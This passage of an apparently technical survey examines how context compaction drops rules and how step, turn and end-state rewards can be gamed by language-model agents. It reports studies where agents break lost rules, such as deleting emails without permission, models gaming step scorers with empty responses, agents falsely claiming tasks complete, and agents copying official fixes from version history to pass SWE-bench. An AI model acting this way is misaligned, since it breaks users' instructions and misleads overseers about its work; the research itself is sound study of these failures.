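Each later compaction works from the previous summary rather than the original record, so lost information stays lost unless the agent finds it again, perhaps in a file. The full log usually still exists in storage, but rereading it is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing a history of 800,000 tokens into a new 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5, and the agent would have to do this for every query. A grader that reads the log once, after the task, costs much less, so the reward can easily depend on information that is no longer in the agent's context.

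Compaction can also help. Jithin VG and Ditto PS (2026), in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, tested their own company's product on 100 programming tasks, using a model with a window of about 49,000 tokens. In long sessions, compaction raised the share of solved tasks from 41 to 53 percent, mainly because a shorter history left the model more room to reason. The gain disappeared when sessions had a 45-minute limit, because writing each summary took several minutes.

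### A station that opens at random

A variant of the petrol-station task shows how much return an agent can lose when its context is cut. The station is open at each step with probability 0.01, independently of the other steps, and the car can visit only when the station is open. The car must still visit exactly once in an endless run. The reward comes from the three-state machine, which reads the full log, so the average return equals the probability of exactly one visit. Unlike the windows in the earlier section, which limited the reward's memory, the window here limits the agent's, so the car sees only the last 100 steps, including the current one. It can tell whether earlier steps are missing but not how many, and it can't leave itself notes.

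One remembered bit makes the task easy. The car goes to the station the first time it opens, sets the bit to "visited" and never goes again. The station almost surely opens eventually, so the car succeeds with probability 1.

Without that bit, the car can't tell whether it visited the station long ago or never did when the station is open, its window shows no visit, and earlier steps are missing. If its policy gives it some chance of visiting in even one such situation, it will almost surely keep visiting forever, because every pattern of openings recurs in an endless run. The same happened to the car that chose at random in the original task.

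To have any chance of success, the car must therefore never visit in these situations. Its first visit has to come during the first 100 steps, while it can still see the whole run. The probability that the station opens at least once in that time is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634.

The car can reach this limit by going at the first opening if that opening comes within the first 100 steps, and never going otherwise. In the remaining 37 percent of runs, it never visits. If the start of a run looked the same as a long wait, then by the same argument the probability of success would be zero.

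A window of 500 steps raises the limit to 99.3 percent, but with the same window the limit is 39 percent if the station opens with a probability of 0.001 per step. The single bit works whatever the probability of opening.

This bit lasts as long as each new summary repeats it. If each compaction keeps the bit with probability 0.95, it survives 10 compactions about 60 percent of the time and 30 compactions about 21 percent of the time. Once the bit is lost, a car that treats its absence as "not yet visited" may go twice, and a car that treats it as "already visited" may never go.

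### How much room a summary needs

One bit is enough for the car because its designer knows which question that bit will be used to answer. But agents usually write a summary before they know what they will need from it. Tirmazi and colleagues studied how long such a summary has to be. In their model, one function turns the record into a message of at most B bits. A question then arrives, and a second function has to compute the answer from the message alone.

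They prove that the smallest B that achieves a given error rate equals a quantity from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. In the corresponding communication problem, Alice holds the record and sends one message to Bob, who holds the question and must answer it. The proof is short because both problems involve the same two functions, so a solution to one also solves the other with the same length and errors. Known lower bounds on the length of Alice's message therefore apply to every summariser, however capable the model is.

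Their example is an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. Because the list could contain just one package, and that could be any package, the agent can only be sure of answering correctly if its summary determines the project's whole set of packages. For N packages out of U possible ones, this takes at least N log₂(U/N) bits. With 1,000 packages out of a million, that is about 10,000 bits, compared with about 20,000 for writing out an identifier for each. If the agent knew in advance which one package the user would ask about, one bit would be enough.

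The same is true of the car. If there are 1,000 stations and the car may later have to decide whether to visit any one of them, it needs 1,000 bits.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context and told the model that it would use the summary only to say whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list. In three runs the error rates were 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555, which is no better than guessing. With the full list still in context, the error rate was 0.02.

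The summaries contained about 14,000 bits, less than one per address, and mostly described the kinds of address on the list. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is on a list, would be wrong about a third of the time at that size. It would need about 144,000 bits to wrongly accept only 1 percent of addresses not on the list. The experiment covers one service and one kind of question, so other summarisers may do better.

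Lack of room doesn't explain every loss, though. A rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" takes a few dozen tokens at most and would fit in almost any summary.

### Rules that disappear from the summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow such rules after compaction. Each session began with a rule in the conversation, followed by harmless tasks and then a request that the rule forbade. The request came with everything the agent needed to carry it out. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address. Chen ran nine tasks three times for each model and condition. The table shows how often the agents did what the rule forbade, in percent.

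| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction | After compaction, rule re-inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

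Two of the models did worse after compaction than with no rule at all. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. But each figure for a single model is based on 27 runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

The effect of compaction depended heavily on the kind of rule. In the five tasks with arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points. In the other four, which concerned acts that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number, the increase was only 6 points. Training helps models follow the second kind of rule even when the summary omits it.

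Chen also compared runs in which the rule survived the summary with runs in which it did not. Three other models judged, by majority vote, whether the rule had survived in each of 81 compaction episodes. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where it survived and in 40 percent of the 63 where it was missing. One of the judges marked the rule as missing every time, so the rule counted as surviving only if both of the others found it.

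Chen tested this more directly by editing the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, but never when he restored it to the same summary. It also never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone was not the cause.

The model that wrote the summary greatly affected how often agents broke the rules. With summaries by GLM-5.1, agents based on three different models broke them in 7 to 13 percent of runs. With summaries by DeepSeek, the rates were 93 percent for the DeepSeek agent, 53 percent for GLM-5.1 and 33 percent for Claude. The agent seems to matter too, since the rates with DeepSeek's summaries differed so widely, although Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent.

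These rates depend on how short the summaries are, and Chen deliberately set a tight limit. As the limit went from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. In another test, violations reached 78 percent after four rounds of compaction.

### Longer sessions and real instructions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used much longer sessions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In one experiment, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, and the user told it not to act until instructed. When the record passed 100,000 tokens, it was compacted, and the user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

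The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present. The 37 percent rate is close to Chen's 40 percent, although the tasks and models were different.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added 15 kinds of instruction to long conversations and then compacted the conversations. On average, only 17 percent of the instructions survived. The chat histories may exaggerate the problem, because each one combined more than 100 separate conversations. A summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first of these as out of date, even if it began with "For the rest of this session". But the open-weight summarisers kept only about 5 percent of the instructions in research sessions, which were single, continuous tasks. In coding sessions with 126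 instructions from real bug reports and feature requests, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

Losses were much smaller in sessions between real users and Claude Code. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 instructions from 44 such sessions and found that the next summary preserved 81 percent of them. The summaries dropped only 6.2 percent of feature requirements, such as a button to add, but 36.8 percent of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch this file", and 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work. A second judge from another company found more losses overall, but the same gap between requirements and the other two kinds.

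Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. The task has three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summary prompt called for constraints that should persist.

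Later summaries start from earlier ones, so losses accumulate. But part of the increase may come from a change in the mix of models being averaged. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two GPT models also compacted far more often, so they produced most of the later summaries.

These losses hardly show in the agents' scores. When Salle and colleagues triggered compaction earlier and more often, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same on the tasks tested. The agents' files remained on disk, and the agents could reread them to find out how far they had got. The rules were only in the conversation, and a test of the finished program doesn't check most of them.

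### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. Salle and colleagues say in their main text that cheating in ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain when agents started to cheat. Their appendix shows that this depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs on the two main tasks, in 10 of them before any compaction. For the two GPT models, this was true of only 1 run out of 21. Most of their violations followed a summary that had dropped the rule, but their summaries dropped most rules, so the timing is weak evidence that losing the rule caused the violation.

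A better comparison treats each summary and each rule separately and excludes runs in which the agent had already cheated. Agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) when the summary omitted it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent) when the summary kept it. All 26 violations were of the ban on internet access. The difference in rates could easily be due to chance. So could a similar difference in the sessions with real users, where agents violated 29 percent of missing instructions that became relevant again and 19 percent of preserved ones.

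The studies differ mainly in what happens after compaction. Chen's agents immediately received a request that the rule forbade, and the inbox agent received a message that invited it to carry on. In ProgramBench, an agent can go through many compactions without having a particular reason to use the internet. The high violation rates therefore apply to moments when the agent's next step would break a rule lost in compaction, and they are weak evidence of how often such moments occur.

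### Putting the rules back

The simplest remedy is to keep rules in a part of the context that isn't summarised. Chen tested three models on the five company rules, putting each rule in several places. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software left intact. It increased them by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

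Users can't usually edit the system message, so Chen also tried copying the rule back into the context after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the original context. The method requires a rule that the software can identify and copy.

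Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of instructions, which the software attached to the summary. The list contained more than 90 percent of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, agents with the list chose the permitted one 93 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for agents with only the summary. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

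Repeating the instruction was less effective in the inbox experiment, where it reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, possibly because the two studies used different kinds of rule. An agent can check Chen's rules against the request, since an address is either inside the company or not. "Don't act until I tell you to" also requires the agent to know whether the user has given permission. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which could suggest that the user had already approved. Agents can break even a visible rule. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 to 33 percent between turns 5 and 16.

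The car already has the rule "visit the station exactly once" but lacks a record that it has been there, so re-inserting the rule after each cut would not help. The software can copy a rule word for word because it stays the same throughout a task, but the record of what the agent has done to follow it changes. The program that runs the three-state machine on the full log for grading could also insert the machine's current state into the agent's context, along with the rule.

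### Training with summaries in the loop

Developers can also train models to work with shortened contexts, and Salle and colleagues mention three examples. MemAgent uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to keep a fixed-length memory while it reads a long input. ReSum trains a separate model to write summaries, then uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to reason from them. The software company Cursor includes summarising in the reinforcement learning of its coding model, Composer.

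When a model writes its own summaries during training, each run becomes a chain of segments. A segment begins with the latest summary and ends when the model writes the next one. The tokens of a summary are actions like any others, so training can make useful summaries more likely. One standard method adjusts the model in the direction

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ),

where R is the score of the whole run, aₜ is the token that the model produced at step t, and cₜ is what it could see at that step. The gradient ∇ log π gives the change in the model that would make that token more likely. This method is correct on average even if R depends on parts of the log that are no longer in cₜ. The reward can therefore read what the agent has lost, and training can still use it.

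Whether it does so depends on what the developer gives the grader. In a two-segment version of the example where the station opens at random, each segment has 100 steps, and the car visits once in the first segment and then writes a summary. If the summary mentions the visit, the car stays away in the second segment. If it doesn't, the car visits again as soon as the station opens, which happens during the second segment with probability 0.63. When the grader reads the full log and gives one point for exactly one visit, the average reward is 1 if the summary mentions the visit and 0.37 if it doesn't, so training favours summaries that include the visit.

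The result changes if the grader reads only the agent's final context, which consists of the last summary and the steps after it. A car gets the full point if it visits in both segments but leaves the first visit out of its summary, or if it visits twice in the first segment but reports only one visit. Because the agent writes part of the evidence for its own score, a false summary can score as high as a true one. This is worse than a reward with a fixed window, which excludes old events but gives the agent no way to misreport them.

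Even if the grader has the full log, training may not teach a model to preserve rules. Suppose one training run in 200 includes a forbidden request after compaction, and an agent without the rule carries it out 40 percent of the time. If a violation and a failed task each lower the reward by one point, omitting the rule from every summary lowers the average reward by 0.002 points per run. If the freed space held details that raised the success rate by 0.3 percentage points, the gain of 0.003 points would outweigh that loss, and training would favour omitting the rule. The developer could increase the penalty or include more runs in which the rule matters. Attaching the rule to every summary automatically, in training and in use, would remove the trade-off, because the model would not need to use any of its summary for the rule.

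## Rewarding each step of reasoning or each turn

The training method described above multiplies the adjustment for every token by the same number, the score of the whole run. If a coding agent works for 40 turns and fails because it deleted a file in turn 12, the method makes all 40 turns less likely, including the sensible ones. These errors average out over many runs, since sensible turns also occur in successful runs, but this can take a long time. Trainers therefore often split the final score into rewards for single reasoning steps or single turns in which the agent uses a tool. Each of these rewards needs its own scoring rule, so the question of how much of the run's history a reward can depend on comes up again at every step.

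### Why one final score is a weak signal

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. According to *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), final scores work well for short reasoning but become sparse and noisy when a run contains tens or hundreds of tool calls.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculate how fast the training signal fades as tasks get longer. In their model, a task has n subproblems, and the agent solves each with probability p once its prerequisites are solved. If the agent is rewarded only for solving every subproblem, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update is proportional to pⁿᐟ². When p is 0.8, this factor is about 0.11 for 20 subproblems and 0.000014 for 100. If the reward is the fraction of subproblems solved, the ratio shrinks in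 proportion to 1/√n. With a separate reward for each turn, it shrinks no faster than 1/log n, under some further conditions.

### How trainers obtain step scores

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 study, human labellers marked whether each step in model-written solutions to maths problems was correct. A program can check final answers, but the researchers knew of no simple way to automate the step labels.

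*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model with one that outputs a score, then trains the model on human-labelled steps to separate correct steps from incorrect ones. Other researchers avoid human labels by having a model complete the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the answer is right, which takes a lot of computation. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate scorer. It compares the probability that the model in training gives each token with the probability that its starting version gave it.

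Process reward models are good at choosing between finished answers. Cheng and colleagues used theirs to pick one of 1,024 answers to each problem in a maths test set, judging each answer by approximately its lowest step score. The chosen answer was correct 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for the most common answer and 42.4 percent for a single attempt.

### Reading the whole prefix or only the latest step

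The scorer in *Stop Summation* reads the problem and every earlier step as well as the current one. A scorer that read only the current step would use less compute, but it would have to give "since n is even" the same score whether those words followed from an earlier step or contradicted one.

The same problem can arise with agents. Suppose a company owes a customer exactly one refund, and a judge scores each of an agent's ten turns by reading that turn alone. A turn with a refund gets x and any other turn gets y, so k refunds earn

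kx + (10 − k)y.

If x is greater than y, the agent does best by issuing a refund in every turn. If x is less than y, it does best by issuing none, and if they are equal, the number of refunds makes no difference. This is the same problem as in the petrol station example. The agent's transcript shows whether it has already issued a refund, but the judge's reward is still memoryless. A judge that reads the last few turns has the same weakness as any reward limited to a window.

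Using the lowest turn score instead of the sum doesn't help. A run with two refunds contains the same kinds of turn as a run with one, so both have the same lowest score. A judge that reads the whole prefix (everything up to and including the current turn) can give one point for the first refund and subtract one for each later refund. A run with one refund then earns a total of 1, and a run with none or two earns 0.

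Reading one turn can be enough if that turn contains the relevant history. If the payment system replied to each refund with the number issued so far, the judge could apply the same rule without reading earlier turns, because the payment system would keep the count that the reward depends on.

Even a scorer that reads the whole prefix has no information about what comes next. Cheng and colleagues found that theirs gave high scores to responses such as "Thank you." and even to empty responses, because it couldn't detect that no solution would follow. A grader that scores the finished response can detect that the solution is missing.

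### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

An argument with three steps that score 0.9 each has a total of 2.7. An argument with five steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 has a total of 4.6, so maximising the sum favours the argument with the bad step. Scoring each argument by its lowest step gives 0.9 and 0.1, which ranks them correctly. The average also ranks this pair correctly, but padding an argument with high-scoring steps can hide a bad one. Thirty steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average about 0.87, which beats three steps at 0.85.

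Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of rewards, but it can maximise the lowest score instead if each step's reward is the change in the lowest score so far. The table shows this for the six-step argument, with the bad step in fourth place and the lowest score starting at 1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
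| Lowest score so far | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Payment | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

When the payments are added up, the intermediate values cancel, so the total is always the last value minus the first, which is the lowest score minus 1. The three-step argument gets −0.1, so it now beats the six-step argument.

This reward requires memory because a step's effect depends on earlier scores as well as its own. A step that scores 0.5 reduces the total reward by 0.4 if the lowest score so far is 0.9, but has no effect if the lowest is already 0.1. The memory needed is the lowest score so far, which a reward machine with 11 states can store if scores are multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1. This number shows how bad the worst step was, but not how many bad steps there were.

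Cheng and colleagues use a different method, which in its simplest form gives the worst step a reward equal to the minimum score and gives the other steps zero. The rewards add up to the right total, but training credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, so it can favour the worse of two possible steps. If the first step scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.6, the first is still the worst, so the second gets 0. If the second scores 0.3 instead, it becomes the worst and gets 0.3, so training favours it even though it lowers the minimum. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the minimum would give these two second steps 0 and −0.2, which ranks them correctly. The reversal occurs only when the new lowest score is positive, and the scorer in the paper usually gives incorrect steps negative scores, so it may matter little in practice.

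The minimum also has a weakness regardless of how the reward is given out. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a model that maximises it has a reason to write as few steps as possible, or even to attempt nothing, since a response with no attempt contains no incorrect step.

### Payments that leave the goal unchanged

Potential-based shaping, the earlier remedy for reward loops, also pays for changes: a move from s to s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). When the state is a transcript, the potential Φ can depend on anything in the past, including the lowest score so far. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that such payments don't change which policies are optimal. For runs that end, this requires four conditions:

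- The payments are added to the original reward and don't replace it.
- The potential depends only on the current state, not on the next action or on later events.
- The payments use the same discount factor as the return.
- Every finished run has the same potential, usually zero, whatever its outcome.

Without discounting, the step rewards in a run add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is always zero, every response to a prompt gets the same total, so the step rewards can't make one response better than another. Step rewards based on the lowest score break the first and last conditions, because they replace the original reward and a finished run keeps its lowest score as its potential. They therefore make the lowest score the goal, which is right only if the designer wants that.

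In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim that the guarantee holds for a method that spreads a response's single score over its tokens according to how much each seems to have contributed. They trained models with nine versions of token rewards and with the single score, then measured how often each model beat the one from before reinforcement learning. All nine versions did better than the single score on one set of dialogues, but only five did on the other.

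The last condition can remove much of the benefit of step rewards. If training credits each step with everything the run earns from then on, shaping lowers that credit by the potential just before the step, whatever the step is. This may reduce noise, but on average it doesn't favour one step over another, so the model still has nothing to learn from if every run fails.

Fu and colleagues drop this condition, so failed runs keep credit for partial progress. They use a language model to extract intermediate results, such as lemmas, from a reference solution. Each segment of a response earns a reward for the new results it reaches. A response that reaches the final answer by another route gets credit for all the intermediate results, so a failure can't score higher than a success. They prove that this reward has the same optimal policies as the final score, provided some policy is certain to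 reach the answer.

This proviso matters when tools are unreliable. Suppose the reference solution has ten results, each worth one point, and the last is the answer. An agent can use a service that completes the task 30 percent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, or take a route that always reaches the first nine results but never the answer. The service earns 3 points on average and the other route earns 9, although only the service ever produces the answer. The proviso holds in principle for a maths problem without tools, because the model could always write a correct solution.

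The potential can also be the chance that the run will succeed if a fixed model continues it. At the end of the run this chance is 1 or 0, the same as the final score, so its changes from step to step add up to the final score minus the starting chance. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a version of this for environments that respond at random. Each action's reward is its advantage, which is how much the action changes the expected final score. The optimal policy stays the same whichever fixed model supplies the estimates.

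Rewarding each step with the current chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, can encourage an agent to delay. Suppose a coding agent has a patch that would pass with probability 0.9 if submitted. If each turn earns the current chance, running the tests another 20 times earns 18 points. If each turn earns the change, the extra tests earn nothing, and ending the run without submitting earns −0.9. Jia and colleagues describe rewarding the current chance as a widely used approach in training language models, and give an example in which it leads to a policy whose final score falls short of the best possible by at least a third of the maximum score.

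### Sum against minimum in training

Cheng and colleagues compared the sum and the minimum by training a maths model with 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems and testing it on five sets of competition-level problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model's average score was about 30, below the 39.5 it had before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version scored 49.3.

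The model learned to plan without solving anything because the scorer gave high scores to steps that planned a solution. Padding did not cause this collapse. The experiment changed the size of the values as well as the order of the responses, because sums get larger as the number of steps grows. The paper attributes the collapse partly to these large values, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse came from the wrong order.

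Taking the minimum only delayed the problem. At about step 270, the model's step scores kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply, as the model began producing irrelevant or empty responses. The same thing happened in every experiment that used step scores alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which scores each step without access to what comes after it, but taking the minimum also favours short responses.

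Adding a check of the final answer on one problem in ten prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3, compared with 48.3 for training on final answers alone. Most of this gap comes from one test with only 40 problems, where the combination scored 82.5 and final answers alone scored 60. Without that test, the averages for step scores, final answers and the combination all lie between 45.3 and 46.0. There is better evidence that step scores speed up learning. On one test, models trained with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent of the training steps, though this comparison leaves out the resources needed to label reasoning steps and run the scorer.

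DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on reasoning and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) relays the reasons in the company's report. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A process reward that comes from a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the scorer needs retraining as the model changes. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also warns that scores from a model become easier to exploit as training goes on.

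The failure at step 270 fits this warning. But these objections concern the scorer's accuracy, not its memory, since a scorer can read the whole history and still score a step wrongly. "Inevitably" may also be too strong when a program checks some of the final answers, although that check can fail too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another model, training collapsed at step 365, after the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted.

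### Whether step scores need less data

Jia and colleagues also asked whether learning from final scores needs more data in principle. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded runs, each labeled only with its total reward. It finds step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then learns from them as if they were real step labels. They prove that this raises the amount of data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. They conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

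The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of rewards for single states and actions, and that the recorded runs cover what a good policy would do. The measure of coverage is the largest value of

(how often the new policy takes action a in state s) / (how often the recorded runs do).

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices each, the recorded runs choose at random, and the best policy makes one particular choice at every step. If the state is only the step number, the ratio is 2. If the state is the full transcript, the ratio is about a million, because the best policy always produces the same transcript, which occurs in only one of 2²⁰ recorded runs on average.

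If the transcript is the state, the first assumption holds for any final score, as the proof about finished responses showed, but the second becomes much harder to meet. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each action adds a token to the context, coverage of states becomes coverage of whole runs. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence that, for language models, final scores are as good as step labels.

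The comparison changes again when the learner chooses its own actions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown parameters. The amount of data needed grows roughly with d² if the learner sees a reward after each step, but exponentially in d if it sees only the total. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals in many other problems.

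The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues for a smaller advantage. It derives a ratio proportional to n/ln n for a chain of n steps, and reports that learning from step labels takes about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. An advantage of this size is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows polynomial factors.

### Turn rewards for agents

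For agents that use tools, a turn is a natural unit to score, but its value often becomes clear only later. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes several ways to score turns. In one, a language model judges each turn. In another, training uses a critic with information about the run that the agent doesn't have. A third derives turn rewards from final results without a separate reward model.

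Tao and colleagues reward each tool call according to how much it changes a value, which is based on how likely a frozen model finds the correct answer given the run so far. The main part of the reward telescopes, so a series of redundant calls doesn't earn more just by being longer. They report that agents improved earlier and that training converged faster.

*TreeHCA* (2026) also derives credit for each turn from the final result. It starts several alternative turns from the same history, which includes the full prefix, and compares how the resulting runs end. The final score is either 1 or 0.

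In *EIBench* (2026), a simulator tracks a simulated user's emotional state and relationship with the agent, and updates both after each reply. The changes serve as turn rewards, so training needs no extra judge. If the rewards are undiscounted differences, they add up to the improvement over the whole conversation, so an agent that upsets the user and then restores the original mood gains nothing. If each improvement instead earned a point and declines carried no penalty, the agent could earn points by repeatedly upsetting and consoling the user. The simulator's stored state works like the state of a reward machine.

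Turn rewards can fail to penalize a violation when the agent's context is cut. *VETTA* (2026) estimates the value of turns from the context that the agent receives, which contains only the history that hasn't been cut. Suppose a turn scorer reads the same context and rewards changes in its rating of the run. The agent breaks a rule, and the rating falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The software then compacts the context, the summary omits the violation, and the rating returns to 0.8. The agent has lost 0.6 and gained it back, so the violation doesn't reduce its total reward for the run. If the agent wrote the summary, training rewards it for leaving the violation out. A scorer that reads the full log, or stores the violation separately, avoids this problem.

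Most of the evidence for turn rewards concerns how often agents complete tasks and how quickly they learn to do so. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers still evaluate these methods largely by whether whole runs succeed. If the test for success doesn't check for a second refund, a method that teaches agents to issue one can score as well as a method that doesn't.

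## Graders that see only the end state or the last message

A test for success can miss a second refund because most tests inspect the result of an agent's work and not the steps it took. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) summarises how common benchmarks work. SWE-bench gives agents 2,294 real issues from GitHub projects and runs each project's tests on the submitted code. WebArena uses programs to check 812 tasks on copies of real websites. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and the grader inspects the final database. Its successor, τ²-bench, also checks the agent's final communication, according to *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026).

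A grader that reads only the agent's last message has even weaker evidence, because the agent writes all of it. Agents in BABA-Bench end each case with a report. Of the 717 reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32 percent) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Such claims were true 88 percent of the time for Claude Opus 5 but only 30 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A grader with only the report would have to tell true claims from false ones by their wording, and training an agent against it could teach the agent to write more convincing false claims.

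### Two runs with the same result

Suppose a coding agent must fix a bug without looking at the official fix, which is still in the project's version history. One agent works out the fix itself and another finds the official fix and copies it, but both submit the same file.

Let e(h) be the end state of a run h. An end-state grader gives the run a score g(e(h)). If an honest run h and a copying run h′ end in the same state, then e(h) = e(h′), so g(e(h)) = g(e(h′)) for every function g.

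So if looking leaves no trace in the end state, no end-state reward is faithful to the rule against looking. If an optimal policy for the reward looks at the official fix, it breaks the rule. If it doesn't, another policy can open the official fix first and then do exactly what the original policy would have done. This second policy reaches the same end states with the same probabilities, so it is also optimal, and it always breaks the rule. This holds even if both policies remember everything.

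In practice, an agent that looks will usually copy, and cheating may then earn a higher expected reward than honest work. If honest attempts pass the tests 60 percent of the time and copying always passes, the expected score is 0.6 for an honest attempt and 1 for copying.

The proof doesn't apply when a violation leaves a mark that the grader can check. If a shop's database keeps a row for every refund, two refunds leave two rows, and the grader can find the second by comparing databases. The final state then contains the information about the past needed to compute the reward. Reading a private file usually leaves no mark, and neither does asking for permission after acting instead of before. A log on the agent's own machine might record these things, but an agent that can edit the log can remove the evidence.

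### Copied fixes that pass the tests

Agents do copy official fixes. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. In one SWE-bench Pro run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 searched the project's version history, found the commit with the official fix and copied it, which earned full marks on the tests.

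Language models judged each run. They could call it a violation only if the transcript showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. The table gives results for SWE-bench Pro. Each model's rate covers only the tasks it passed, and the newest models passed fewer, so their totals are smaller. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt on it contained one.

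| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The sharp fall in the newest models may not reflect a change in the models themselves, because access to version history and the internet differed between sets of runs. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute the fall to better alignment. The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31. The judges matched all 31 of those labels, but the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed were presumably harder to judge.

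Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. A ranking based on tests alone would place Fable 5.1 lower, even though most of Fable 5's extra passes were not legitimate.

### Violations that remain in the final files

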